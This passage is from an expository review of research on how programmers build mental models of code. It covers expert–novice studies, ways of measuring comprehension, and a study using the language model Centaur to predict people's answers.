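The students also made more errors on the object-oriented programs overall (24% against 13%), perhaps because they had been using classes for only about eight weeks. The best quarter of students gave just one wrong answer to the function questions on these programs, while the weakest quarter got 39% wrong, which isn't much better than guessing.

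In 1999 Wiedenbeck, Ramalingam, Sarasamma and Corritore compared students who had learned either the procedural (step-by-step) style or the object-oriented one. On a short program, the object-oriented students did better on questions about function. On a longer program with more advanced features, the procedural students did better on every kind of question, but their program model was still stronger than their situation model. Object-oriented code may help a beginner see what one class is for, but the purpose of a longer program depends on how several classes work together.

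### Experts, students and two kinds of task

Burkhardt and colleagues varied expertise and task in one experiment and tested everyone twice. They recruited 30 professional C++ programmers and 21 advanced computer science students who knew C but had only basic knowledge of object-oriented programming. The program managed staff, students and courses at a small university. It had about 550 lines of C++, with ten classes in 23 files and few comments.

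The participants studied the university program for 35 minutes and then answered 54 yes-or-no questions, with at most 30 seconds for each. For the next 90 minutes, about half of them documented the program for a future maintainer. The others designed and wrote a database for a library, reusing whatever they liked from the university program. Everyone then answered a second, matching list of 54 questions. The researchers varied which list came first.

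Questions about the program model covered exact fragments of code, the order of steps, and what individual routines did. Questions about the situation model covered the classes and their relationships, the program's goals, calls between classes, and data flow. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the 90 minutes.

| Readers and task | Program model | Situation model |
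|---|---|---|
| Experts, documentation | 59.9 → 64.3 | 73.7 → 81.8 |
| Students, documentation | 57.8 → 65.6 | 67.8 → 69.4 |
| Experts, reuse | 55.6 → 59.7 | 73.1 → 75.5 |
| Students, reuse | 57.8 → 54.4 | 63.0 → 75.2 |

Every group scored higher on the situation model than on the program model, both times. In their first report on the experiment in 1997, Burkhardt and colleagues concluded that the situation model was better developed even early on, and suggested that object-oriented code makes it easier to build. In 2002 they withdrew the comparison because they couldn't establish that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

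They were right to withdraw it. One question testing the situation model was whether the program defines a `Student` class, which a reader can answer by remembering a name from the code, without inferring anything about universities. A typical question testing the program model was whether a quoted line of C++ occurs in the program's 550 lines.

A breakdown in the 1997 report makes the lead look even less like an early grasp of purpose. People correctly answered 79% of the questions on classes, their relationships and goals, but only 60% of those on data flow and calls between classes. They scored 59% on the program model, to which data flow arguably belongs, so almost all of the lead came from the more static questions.

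Comparisons between groups are safer, since everyone answered the same questions. Experts did better than students on the situation model (76% against 69%) but not on the program model (60% against 59%). Burkhardt and colleagues had predicted this because advanced students already know how to read loops and conditions but know fewer programming plans. However, if people guess whenever they don't know, a score of 59% means they knew the answer to only about a fifth of the questions. When scores are this close to chance, experts might know more than students about how the program runs and still score about the same.

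The documentation that experts and students wrote supports the difference between their situation models. Experts wrote an average of 30 comments in header files, which declare what each class contains, and 10 in the files with the working code. Students averaged 11 in header files and 30 in the working code. Within the working code, two-thirds of the students' comments were about code inside a routine, compared with under a third of the experts'.

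The effects of the task only partly matched Détienne's expectation that documentation would strengthen the program model and reuse would strengthen the situation model. People who documented the program improved on both, and the experts' situation model gained more than their program model. Burkhardt and colleagues decided afterwards to treat documentation as a neutral task, which preserves the theory only by dropping one of its predictions. The experts who reused code didn't improve significantly on either model. They may already have known enough about the program, or may have spent their time on the library.

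Only the students who reused code behaved as expected. Their situation model scores rose by 12 points to the experts' level, while their program model scores fell slightly. Students who spent the same 90 minutes on documentation gained less than two points on the situation model. This comparison helps because Pennington's second study, as Détienne points out, couldn't separate the effect of modifying the program from that of spending more time with it. A task that requires a situation model may improve the one students form, but extra time alone evidently doesn't.

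Each group had only about ten students, though, and the group that reused code had started with the lowest situation score. Part of its gain could be a return to a more typical score.

### Experts over a longer period

Most of these readers saw a program for a few minutes or hours. *A comparison of program comprehension by procedural and object-oriented programmers* (Corritore, 1996) followed 30 experts through two sessions a week apart. The experts studied a program, answered questions, made three modifications and answered more questions.

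The object-oriented experts began with a global model that was closer to the problem domain, and it became more balanced after the modifications. This is roughly the reverse of what Pennington found. The procedural experts began with a model closer to the details of the text, and it hardly changed after three modifications, although a single modification had been enough to change the balance in the models of Pennington's professionals.

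The result for the procedural experts is uncertain. *Extended Online Appendix* summarizes a 1999 article by Corritore and Wiedenbeck, apparently about the same 30 people, and says that the procedural experts emphasized the domain from the start. In both accounts, the object-oriented experts emphasized the domain from the start.

Corritore and Wiedenbeck, in *An exploratory study of program comprehension strategies of procedural and object-oriented programmers*, found that object-oriented experts read mainly top-down at first and turned to the details later. Procedural experts worked more bottom-up from the start, and increasingly so during the modifications. But programmers who work in different languages also differ in training and experience, so the language may not be the only cause.

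Familiarity with the domain also matters. *Extended Online Appendix* also summarizes a 1998 study in which Shaft and Vessey asked professionals to read programs from familiar and unfamiliar domains. Some read top-down when they knew the domain and bottom-up when they didn't, while others worked the same way in both. The order can also depend on the task. In a 2004 study by Parkin, programmers fixing a fault formed an idea of the domain before they built a program model, while those adding a feature turned to the code sooner.

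### Spreadsheets and visual languages

A spreadsheet formula names the cells whose values it uses, and the software works out the order of calculation. Readers can therefore see the data flow directly, but there is almost no control flow to read. *Mental Representation and Imagery in Program Comprehension* (Navarro-Prieto and Cañas, 1999) compared spreadsheet programmers with programmers in C, a procedural language. The C programmers seemed to form a representation based on control flow first, whereas the spreadsheet programmers' representations were based on data flow in every situation tested.

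*Extended Online Appendix* reports that the 2001 version of the study gave primed recognition and grouping tasks to people who had studied or modified a program, a method closer to Pennington's priming test than to a quiz. The appendix describes the outcome more mildly, saying that spreadsheet programmers developed equally good knowledge of control flow and data flow. In both accounts, programmers knew control flow better than data flow only in C.

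Navarro-Prieto and Cañas had expected this because they thought mental images give people quicker access to a program's meaning. *Are visual programming languages better?*, the 2001 version, makes the same argument. But spreadsheets differ from C in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of imagery. A simpler explanation is that readers first pick up whatever relations the notation makes visible. The result also doesn't mean that readers formed a situation model first, since they can follow data flow without knowing the domain.

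Relatedness ratings gave a different result for text-based code. Green and Navarro, in *Programming Plans, Imagery, and Visual Programming*, studied Basic, spreadsheets and a visual language. According to *Extended Online Appendix*, people read a program one fragment at a time and rated how closely pairs of fragments were related. The ratings matched the program's goals in Basic, its objects in the spreadsheet, and both in the visual language, so control flow didn't dominate even in Basic. However, people may judge relatedness by purpose when asked to think about it and still remember the code in the order it runs.

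The table sets these comparisons beside Pennington's longer program.

| Study | Code | Readers | Task | Which model led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington | COBOL, FORTRAN | Professionals | Study, then modify | Program, then situation |
| Corritore and Wiedenbeck, 1991 | Pascal | Students | Study | Program |
| Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck | Imperative C++ | Students | Study | Program |
| Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck | Object-oriented C++ | Students | Study | Situation |
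| Wiedenbeck and others, 1999 | Longer procedural program | Students | Study twice | Program |
| Burkhardt and colleagues | Object-oriented C++ | Experts, students | Study, then document or reuse | Situation scores higher, but not comparable |
| Corritore | Object-oriented | Experts | Study, then modify | Situation, then more balanced |
| Corritore | Procedural | Experts | Study, then modify | Mixed; accounts differ on emphasis |
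| Navarro-Prieto and Cañas | C | Programmers | Study or modify | Control flow first |
| Navarro-Prieto and Cañas | Spreadsheets | Programmers | Study or modify | Data flow |

### Earlier, necessary or stronger

The claim that readers build the program model before the situation model is fairly well supported for procedural code, at least among students, but doubtful for object-oriented code. Most of these experiments can't test the claim directly, because a score after two minutes of study shows which model is more developed at that point, and either could have been more developed after 20 seconds.

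Davies (2000) therefore varied how long people saw a program, reasoning that answers after a very short look may reveal what programmers look for first. After the longer look, novices answered 72% of the control-flow questions correctly and no more than 45% in any other category. Experts scored between 62% and 74% in all five categories. Davies reports that the differences between categories were not significant, which is surprising given how large some of them are. If the pattern is real, by the time most experiments test experts, they no longer do noticeably better on control flow than on the other categories.

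Whether readers need a program model in order to build a situation model is much harder to say. To find out, an experimenter would have to interfere with one model and see what happens to the other. Two studies in *Extended Online Appendix* come close to doing this. In 1994 Teasley gave novices programs with either meaningful or nonsense variable names. The nonsense names reduced what they learned about function but not what they learned about operations and control flow, so a reader can evidently have a sound program model and still miss the program's purpose. This result is compatible with the situation model depending on the program model, but it could also occur without that dependence.

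In 2001 Mosemann and Wiedenbeck had novices read a program in text order, in execution order or along the data flow. Following the data flow helped them least. This suggests that beginners need some sense of sequence, although these novices probably had little practice reading any other way.

Other results make it unlikely that the situation model strictly depends on the program model. Burkhardt and colleagues' students improved their situation model through reuse while their program model did not change, and Corritore's object-oriented experts understood the domain well before they understood the code equally well. They must have picked up some details of the code, but a reader may be able to recognize a program's purpose from a few lines without having a program model of the whole.

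The idea that the program model is still stronger at the end has the least support. Pennington's own results for experienced programmers after the modification contradict it, and Corritore's object-oriented experts ended with a more balanced model. The idea describes students better. In the 1999 experiment with the longer program, procedural students still had a stronger program model after two study sessions and with the code visible during the last questions. But in another 1999 experiment, by Wiedenbeck and Ramalingam, the more advanced students had balanced models whichever style they had learned.

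All three claims also assume that the program model is one thing, which Khazaei and Jackson's 2002 experiment gives some reason to doubt. Students read an object-oriented program and an event-driven one, in which routines run in response to events such as a mouse click. In both, they did badly on elementary operations but well on control flow, data flow, function and state. If readers can know the order in which a program runs without remembering its individual operations, a single score for the program model doesn't separate knowledge of control flow from knowledge of operations.

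### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would repeatedly test the same readers in two languages, one procedural and one object-oriented, with which they have equal experience. Researchers would write several small programs in both languages, using the same variable names, and each person would read half of the programs in one language and the rest in the other. Readers would answer new questions after one, five and twenty minutes, and again after modifying the program. Researchers would choose questions on control flow and function that people find equally hard when they can see the listing. Early questions might teach readers what to look for, so some readers would answer questions at only one of the four points.

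If readers understood control flow best after one minute in both languages, Pennington's result wasn't due to the use of COBOL and FORTRAN. If this happened only in the procedural language, the choice of languages probably did contribute to her result. If the advantage appeared early but disappeared after readers modified the program, and readers who spent the same time on further study kept it, the modification task would explain the change better than time.

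Testing whether the situation model depends on the program model would require another group of readers. They would see the same lines and names in a shuffled order, so that they couldn't easily tell how the program runs. Researchers would ask them about control flow to check that they hadn't worked it out. If they still answered questions about function as well as readers of the intact program did, they would have found the program's purpose without knowing its control flow.

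## What experts remember and what they overlook

An expert who thinks of several lines of code as "an average" may still remember the lines, or may remember only that they compute an average. Beth Adelson's experiments in the early 1980s suggested that experts lose some of the details, but a 1993 study found that experts also remember the details better than novices do.

### Shuffled lines from three programs

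Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, asked five novices and five experts to learn 16 lines of code. The lines came from a sorting routine and two routines for drawing random samples, written in PPL, a language similar to APL. In each of nine trials, the participants saw the lines one at a time in a new random order and then recalled as many as they could. Nobody told them how the lines belonged together.

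People tend to recall related items together, so the order of recall shows how they organized the material. The novices grouped the lines by syntax, with assignments in one group, conditions in another and the openings of loops in a third. The experts grouped them by program. Every expert recalled each program's lines in the order a computer would run them, while the novices recalled the lines within each group in no particular order. The conference paper says that the novices recalled more lines, but Adelson's journal article on the experiment says that the experts did, so the conference paper is probably mistaken.

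Adelson concluded that experts organize code by what it does. But the lines of a sorting routine both share a purpose and run one after another, so the experts' groups don't show which relation they used to group the lines. The order within the groups follows control flow, which fits Détienne's view that experts know control structures as well as plans. The experiment used only ten people and 16 lines, so it provides little evidence about how programmers remember code they read in its normal order.

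### When novices beat experts

Adelson then tested whether experts reading whole programs concentrate on what the programs do, while novices concentrate on how they work. For each of eight PPL programs, she prepared an abstract flow chart and question about what the program did, and a concrete flow chart and question about how it did it. For the order-average program, an abstract question might be whether the report leaves out clients who ordered nothing, and a concrete one might be what makes the loop stop.

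Participants studied one of the charts until they said they understood it. They then saw the program with a question and wrote down the answer. The chart was meant to make them think about the code at one level, but the question sometimes required the other. Adelson reasoned that a mismatch should slow people down unless the question called for the kind of representation they normally form.

| Chart studied first | Question about what the program does | Question about how it works |
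|---|---|---|
| Abstract | No difference | Novices faster |
| Concrete | Experts faster | No difference |

Novices did better than experts on concrete questions after both groups had studied an abstract chart. Adelson's explanation is that the novices could quickly return to the details because they were used to thinking about them, while the experts had to form a kind of representation that neither the chart nor their own habits had prepared them for.

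Habit explains the experts' errors better than the charts do. Studying a program's purpose in a chart may have given them less reason to look at its loop, but participants who saw only the code showed the same pattern of errors, with novices doing well on concrete questions and experts on abstract ones.

*When novices surpass experts* (Adelson, 1984) presents the full case that experts, left to themselves, represent what a program does, while novices represent how it functions. The participants were 42 novice students and 42 teaching assistants acting as experts, according to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015). *Extended Online Appendix* describes a second experiment in Adelson's article, in which an abstract or concrete task involving debugging replaced the charts.

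After seeing a concrete chart, experts answered concrete questions as fast as the novices, so the results don't show that experts are unable to grasp the details. In the 1981 version, they could also see the program as they answered, so a slow answer means they took longer to work out a detail, not that they had forgotten it.

Novices can pay close attention to how code runs and still misunderstand it, so the results don't show that they understand mechanisms well. In a study by Kahney that Feitelson describes, more than half of the 30 novices seemed to think that recursion, in which a routine calls itself, was a kind of loop. Only three really understood it, compared with eight of nine more experienced students.

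### Eleven questions about one program

Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, compared 20 students who had just finished a first course in Pascal with 20 professionals, whose median experience was seven years. They expected an expert's representation of a program to have five characteristics:

- It is hierarchical, so the expert knows which routines call which.
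- It links goals to the code that achieves them.
- It builds on familiar patterns, such as a search for the largest value.
- It connects the parts of the program, for instance by following a value that has different names in different routines.
- It is grounded in the text, so the expert knows where things are.

All participants studied a 135-line Pascal program for 15 minutes. It handled student data and had a main program, nine routines, meaningful names and no comments. The researchers then took the listing away and asked 11 questions. For each characteristic, at least one question required it and another covered similar material without requiring it. The table gives average scores and a separate score for how two routines achieved their goals.

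| Characteristic | What people had to do | Experts | Novices | Maximum | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Say which routines call which | 6.03 | 3.40 | 7 | Yes |
| Hierarchy | List the routines' names | 4.25 | 2.85 | 7 | No |
| Goals and code | Describe the goals of two routines | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 | Yes |
| Goals and code | Describe how those routines work | 2.90 | 0.85 | 4 | Yes |
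| Goals and code | Describe the whole program's goals | 6.15 | 5.50 | 7 | No |
| Patterns | Label fairly complex patterns | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4 | Yes |
| Patterns | Label very simple patterns | 4 | 3.7 | 4 | No |
| Connection | Match different names for the same data | 3.55 | 1.43 | 7 | Yes |
| Connection | List the main variables | 4.80 | 3.90 | 7 | No |
| Grounding | Place routines in an outline | 8.8 | 6.7 | 9 | Yes |
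| Grounding | Match variables to routines | 5.63 | 1.65 | 10 | Yes |
| Grounding | Say where standard elements go | 9.3 | 9.1 | 10 | No |

The researchers used the easier questions to check that the experts didn't just have better memories, but the check is only partial. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on two of these questions, which left little room for a difference. On the list of routine names, the experts scored 50% higher than the novices. The researchers counted this as "no difference" partly because they had set a strict significance threshold to allow for testing 11 questions.

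Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts give up detail for abstraction. The experts described 73% of what the researchers looked for in the two routines' methods, and the novices described 21%. The gap was smaller for the same routines' goals (74% against 40%) and smallest for the goals of the whole program (88% against 79%). Novices could say what the program was for but had trouble explaining how its parts did it. Fix and colleagues had expected this because they agreed with Letovsky that names often reveal a program's overall goals and each line is easy enough to understand on its own, but connecting the two is difficult.

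The experts still forgot a lot. They matched only about half of the different names for the same data and placed just over half of the variables in the right routines. A few said that they would normally read a program for a specific reason, such as finding a fault, and hadn't been sure what to focus on. Fix and colleagues therefore claim only that experts can form such a broad representation, not that they always do.

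### Why the best readers followed control flow

Experts showed less knowledge of how a program works than novices did in Adelson's experiment, but much more in Fix and colleagues' study. With the university program that Burkhardt and colleagues used, experts and students had almost the same program-model scores. The students' level explains part of the difference between Fix's and Burkhardt's results, since Burkhardt's students were advanced and Fix's had taken only one course, but it doesn't explain Adelson's result.

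Pennington's best comprehenders showed the largest priming effect for control flow. They should have shown the smallest if expertise replaced knowledge of how a program runs with knowledge of its purpose.

Much of the conflict comes from the word "abstract". Adelson uses it for what a program does. But a reader who remembers the order-average program as "set up, go through the records, calculate, print" also has an abstract representation, which omits every variable and value but keeps the control flow. Ye and Salvendy's *Expert-novice knowledge of computer programming at different levels of abstraction* distinguishes five levels (objective, conceptual, functional, logical and physical) instead of Adelson's two. Experts could remember the order of a program's main steps but forget the details of each one. Their memory would then be "abstract" in Adelson's sense and organized by control flow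 in Pennington's. The experts who learned the shuffled lines seem to have done something similar when they grouped the lines by program and recalled each program in running order.

The two researchers also compared different groups of people. Pennington's study included no novices, so her best readers might have known more about control flow than other professionals but still have been slower than a student who focuses almost entirely on it.

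The task probably also affects what experts remember. Pennington's programmers soon learned from her repeated questions that details mattered, while Adelson's abstract charts gave the impression that they didn't. *Extended Online Appendix* summarizes a study by Boehm-Davis, Holt and Schultz in which experts formed more complex representations when they had to make a more difficult change, while novices' representations depended mainly on the program's structure and content. Experts evidently adjust how much they take in according to what they expect to need.

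The time allowed is a less convincing explanation. Pennington's programmers had much more time per line than Fix's, yet skilled readers in both studies knew a good deal about how the code ran. Adelson's participants decided for themselves when they had understood a chart, so time pressure can't have forced the experts to move on, though they may have chosen to as soon as they knew the purpose.

These explanations are compatible, but no one has tested them together. An experimenter could give the same professionals and students one set of programs, vary whether they expect questions about purpose or mechanism, and ask separately about the order of steps and the details within each step.

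### An average with the wrong count

Experts may be most likely to overlook details that they think they can predict. Suppose a colleague tidies up the order-average program. He sees that nothing uses the average over all clients, so he deletes line 12. In the process he accidentally copies its divisor into line 13. The program now ends like this:

```python
active_clients = count_clients - inactive_clients      # 11
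active_avg = total_orders / count_clients              # 13
print("Average order, ordering clients:", active_avg)  # 14
```

The code prints 30 / 5 = 6.0 instead of 30 / 3 = 10.0. An expert reading it sees a running total, a counter, the number of active clients and a division. She correctly recognizes an averaging routine and learns from the label in line 14 which average it should compute. If she stops there, she will miss the fault. If she is later asked what line 13 divides by, she might say `active_clients`, because a correct version would divide by that.

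Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, argue that experts can infer items they would otherwise forget, but may then confuse what they inferred with what they saw. In the missing-line test, experienced programmers wrote the line a conventional program would contain, even though it was wrong. In a 1991 study summarized in *Extended Online Appendix*, Wiedenbeck concluded that beacons reduce how much people study a program and run it in their heads. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did, and false beacons tended to mislead people about the program's function.

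There is similar evidence from medicine. Eva, Norman and colleagues asked students, residents and internists to diagnose written cases, then tested their memory of the cases. The students consistently remembered more than the internists, in tests that included free recall, cued recall and recognition. If the experts had stored the details in a compressed form, cues should have helped them recover more. The researchers think that students work through the features of a case more thoroughly, while experts read it as a whole. This supports the view that abstraction can replace detail, but it may apply less to code, because a doctor can often make a correct diagnosis without remembering every symptom, whereas one wrong variable can ruin a calculation.

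None of this shows how often professional programmers would miss the wrong divisor. Adelson and Fix tested what people understood or remembered about code, not whether they noticed a small error in a familiar routine. Their programs were small exercises, and the experts in Adelson's larger study were teaching assistants. Greater expertise might reduce the problem. *Inflexibility of Experts*, a study of chess masters, concludes that experts become less inflexible as their expertise increases.

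Experts may also check their first impression. Feitelson describes an eye-tracking study by Bednarik and Tukiainen in which people could read code or watch an animation of it running. The more experienced participants, with about six years of programming on average, read the code to form a hypothesis and then verified it with one or a few animations. Those with about a year and a half of experience used animations to find out what the program did. An expert who ran the order-average program on the five clients would get 6.0 and could see at once that something was wrong, because every client who ordered had ordered at least 6 units and two had ordered 12.

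A beginner who traced every line would also get 6.0 and know that the program divided by 5. But he would have no reason to object unless he asked which clients the average was supposed to cover.

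## How to measure which model a reader has built

A beginner who traces the code and gets 6.0 for the faulty average has understood something different from an expert who knows which average the sales office wants, but both could get the same overall comprehension score. To tell their models apart, researchers have to infer them from something they can observe, such as answers, reaction times or changes to the code.

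### Yes-or-no questions

The most direct measure is a quiz with separate questions about control flow and function. Suppose two readers answer four questions about the order-average program from memory. Ines followed the loop carefully but doesn't know what the records stand for, while Paul knows what the report is for but ignored the loop. Each knows two of the answers and guesses the other two.

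| Question | Kind | Correct answer | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program check `quantity` for zero before it fetches the next record? | Control flow | Yes | Yes | Yes (lucky guess) |
| Does it compute `active_clients` once for every client? | Control flow | No | No | Yes (wrong guess) |
| Does it show how much the average ordering client bought? | Function | Yes | Yes (lucky guess) | Yes |
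| Does it show what share of clients ordered nothing? | Function | No | Yes (wrong guess) | No |

Both readers score three out of four, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Their separate scores for each category differ in the right direction, but only by luck. Ines had a one in four chance of guessing both function questions correctly, which would have given her a perfect score. Someone who guesses all four answers has a one in eight chance of getting one category all right and the other all wrong, which would make them look like a reader with exactly one model.

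Longer quizzes help, but less than one might expect. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right, because 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers include at least 8 right ones. Among 20 guessers, the chance that at least one scores that high is about two-thirds.

When Pennington used people's explanations to correct for guessing in her second study, the stronger group's error rate rose from 25% to 40%. The rate would have risen to about 50% if those who didn't know an answer had tossed a coin, so some of the wrong answers probably came from mistaken beliefs, which a formula that corrects for guessing can't detect.

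A harder problem is that questions in different categories may differ in difficulty. Paul could answer the third question just by remembering the label the program prints. Burkhardt and colleagues withdrew their comparison of the two models for this reason. Pennington had only nine or ten questions in each category, spread over eight programs. The COBOL and FORTRAN programmers' error patterns differed reliably when she tested across programmers, but not when she tested across questions, so other questions might have produced a different contrast.

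The result can also depend on which model the experimenter assigns data flow to. For example, a reader might answer 9 of 10 data flow questions correctly by tracing values, and 5 of 10 function questions correctly by guessing. An experimenter who assigns both categories to the situation model would give her a situation model score of 70%, although she knows nothing about the program's purpose.

### Priming and recall

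People can't easily guess their way to a good result on a priming test, because it doesn't ask them what they understand. But the effect is small, about a tenth of a second in Pennington's experiment, and researchers have to average over many responses to see it, so the test can't show which model a particular reader has built.

Pennington also pointed out that if priming had no effect, she wouldn't know what was wrong with her hypotheses. Since all the items were lines of code, the test measures how a reader organizes those lines, not whether the reader knows anything about clients.

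Many early researchers relied on recall. Bidlake and colleagues reviewed research on mental representations of programs, and their *Extended Online Appendix* describes each study's method. In 15 of its first 36 entries, which run from 1976 to 1994, people had to recall or reproduce code. Only three entries describe separate questions about categories such as control flow and function.

Recall is poor evidence of which model a reader used, because people can reconstruct a line from either its place in the sequence or its purpose. There is reason to think that good recall goes with good understanding in general, since Schmidt's 1986 recall study found that experienced programmers connected related statements in a meaningful program more quickly than novices did.

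### Summaries in the reader's own words

In a free summary, people choose what to mention without hints from an experimenter's questions. Researchers then have to code the statements. Good and Brna, like Pennington, classified them in two ways. Their scheme for free descriptions of programs covers the kind of information in a statement and how the statement describes objects.

The order-average program shows why one classification isn't enough. These four statements could all appear in accurate summaries:

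| Statement | Information | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| It reads records until it gets to the end marker. | Procedure | Program |
| It goes through the clients and counts those who ordered nothing. | Procedure | Domain |
| It averages the numbers that aren't zero. | Function | Program |
| It shows how much a typical ordering client bought this month. | Function | Domain |

A researcher who looked only for domain words would count the second statement as evidence of a situation model, but its author may just have copied "clients" from a variable name. A researcher who looked only for function would also count the third, but its author may not know that the program has anything to do with sales. The fourth is the best evidence of a situation model in Pennington's sense.

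Coders also need to check whether a statement is true, since a confident description of the wrong report would otherwise count as a situation model. They can't treat an omission as ignorance, because people leave out what they think their audience already knows. After Pennington's modification task, for example, many programmers referred back to their first summary and described only their changes, so she couldn't analyze the second set in the same way. An experimenter who wants to compare summaries over time should ask for a complete description each time, preferably for someone who hasn't seen the earlier one.

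### Thinking aloud

Think-aloud recordings are the best source on how understanding develops, because they show the order in which a reader forms and drops ideas. A quiz at the end can't show that one reader guessed the program's purpose from the file name while another never considered the name.

But people don't say everything they think, and what they do say can be hard to classify, as Vans's overlapping categories show. Talking may also change the model a reader builds, as it seems to have done in Pennington's second study. A researcher who uses this method to find out whether readers form situation models may be encouraging them to do so. Including a silent group, as Pennington did, at least shows how large this effect is.

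Recordings are more convincing when they also predict another result, such as success at a task. In a 1987 study by Littman and colleagues that Wyrich describes, some programmers systematically traced data between routines, while others read only what they thought they needed. The systematic readers were more successful at changing the program. Both groups had learned what the parts of the program did, but only the systematic readers had also learned how those parts interacted when it ran. This shows that the difference in the recordings mattered, though the systematic readers may also have already been better programmers.

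### Changes and planted faults

Modification tasks are closer to real work than quizzes and are hard to complete by luck. Different changes can also require different models. In the earlier examples, the reader who knew only how the program ran went wrong when the meaning of a record changed, and the reader who knew only its purpose went wrong when he had to alter the loop.

A failed modification is harder to interpret, because a programmer may understand the program but misunderstand the request or choose a bad solution. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä et al., 2022) describes a separate "task mental model" of the task and its solution. Some researchers include the program itself in this model and others don't, so using the term doesn't establish what a failed modification measures. Programmers also return to the code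 with a new purpose when they make a change, so the test may alter the model it is supposed to measure.

With mutations, the experimenter knows exactly what the reader should find. Wyrich describes Gilmore's theory that people find faults by noticing a mismatch between their representations of the program and the problem. If the theory is right, finding most mutations requires some of both models.

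Suppose an experimenter deletes line 10 of the order-average program, so that the loop tests the same record forever. Ines can find this fault without knowing anything about sales. If the experimenter instead changes the divisor in line 13 to `count_clients` and removes the printed label, Ines will see the division but have no reason to object. Paul would object if he noticed it, but he doesn't read the calculation closely. So some mutations can test the program model almost on its own, but it is hard to think of one that tests only the situation model. The experimenter must also include programs without faults, or someone who calls every program faulty will get full marks.

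Researchers often use the time people take to find a fault as a measure of general comprehension. In one such experiment, by Hofmeister and colleagues, professional C# developers found faults faster when the names in the code were whole words instead of letters or abbreviations. The words might have helped them understand the program's purpose, or just made the variables easier to keep track of. Speed alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. According to *Extended Online Appendix*, the findings of Vessey's 1987 study don't support using debugging tasks to determine what knowledge structures programmers have.

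### Eye tracking and brain imaging

Eye tracking shows what people looked at and in what order, but the length of a look is ambiguous, as it was in Crosby and colleagues' experiment. Eye tracking is more useful when combined with another measure, such as comprehension questions. For example, a reader who correctly answers a question about a loop without having looked at it was probably guessing.

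Brain imaging is an even less direct measure of what a reader's model contains. Wyrich describes the first study of code comprehension to use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen levels to estimate which parts of the brain are active. In that study, Siegmund and colleagues compared people's brain activity when working out what code did and when searching code for syntax errors. Comprehension involved more activity in five regions that earlier research had linked to working memory, attention and language.

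The comparison helps exclude brain activity that comes from just looking at code. But following a loop and working out what a report is for could both require memory, attention and language. Later work found less activity in these regions when code contained meaningful beacons, which suggests that beacons save effort. The finding doesn't show whether readers used the saved effort to understand the code's purpose or stopped reading sooner. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to ask people equally difficult questions about the control flow and function of the same code, and find a difference in brain activity that predicts their answers about new programs.

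### What the reviews found

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) maps the designs of 95 studies published from 1979 to 2019. Researchers rarely defined comprehension, and in practice it meant whatever their task measured, such as correct answers about a function in C or the time needed to find a bug. In 67 studies, they investigated how something else affected comprehension, and in the other 28 they looked for correlations with it. They never investigated what effects comprehension has. In seven studies, they called what they measured "readability", although code can be easy to read and still hard to understand.

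Only three of the 95 studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed had mental models as a theme. This somewhat overstates the neglect, because the review included only studies that measured how well people understood code from the bottom up, and left out studies of how they go about understanding it. Still, some common precautions would make a situation model hard to detect. In 15 studies, the researchers obscured names or removed beacons and comments to force people to read line by line. In ten, they chose code that required no special domain knowledge. These are sensible ways to keep some people from having an unfair advantage, but they also remove much of what a reader needs to work out what the code is for. A study that takes these precautions may measure the program model well but report the result as "comprehension".

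Wyrich later defined comprehension as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". The meaning includes what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Accomplishment depends on the reader's goal, so someone looking for a fault may not need a complete model. By this standard, Paul may understand the program well enough to explain the report to a manager but not nearly well enough to edit the loop. Researchers using this definition must state the reader's goal, though it doesn't specify how to weigh the two models.

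The definition also allows self-ratings as a measure, although Wyrich illustrates their weakness with an imaginary museum visitor who looks at a printed program for half a minute and says he understands it. Ines and Paul might both rate their understanding five out of five, Ines because she can follow every line and Paul because he knows what the report is for. A reader who doesn't realize she lacks the second model has no reason to lower her rating. Self-ratings can help identify people who are confident and wrong, but only alongside a test of what they understood.

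Heinonen and colleagues reviewed 187 articles from 1977 to 2020 on programmers' mental models of programs, tasks and programming concepts. They found a core of agreement about what mental models are, but also poorly defined constructs, no shared knowledge base, and many studies that don't build on earlier results. Bidlake and colleagues reviewed a narrower set of 72 studies on how people represent code. Both reviews suggest that the many existing experiments have established less than they should have, because researchers rarely repeat an earlier study's questions with new readers.

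### Predicting answers with Centaur

Another approach is to predict people's answers. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They used Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues had trained on people's responses in 160 psychological experiments, none of which involved understanding programs.

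Lehmen and colleagues found suitable data in nine of the 95 studies in the mapping. For each participant, they gave the model the task description, the code and the person's earlier answers, then measured the probability it assigned to the person's actual next answer. The score is the average negative log likelihood, which is zero for perfect predictions and rises as the model assigns less probability to the actual answers.

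Centaur scored 1.63 and its base model, the original Llama, scored 1.85. As probabilities, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the real answer a 20% chance and Llama gave it 16%. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies, about equally well in one and slightly worse in another. In a small study where every answer was yes or no, Centaur scored 0.46 and Llama 0.62, while a coin toss would score 0.69. Centaur is still far from reliably predicting what a particular person will say.

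The average is also a weaker measure of comprehension than it seems. More than half of the roughly 25,600 responses were readability ratings, and 12,100 of these came from one study. In that study and three others, removing the code made relatively little difference to either model's predictions. Both models could apparently predict almost as well from the instructions and the person's earlier ratings.

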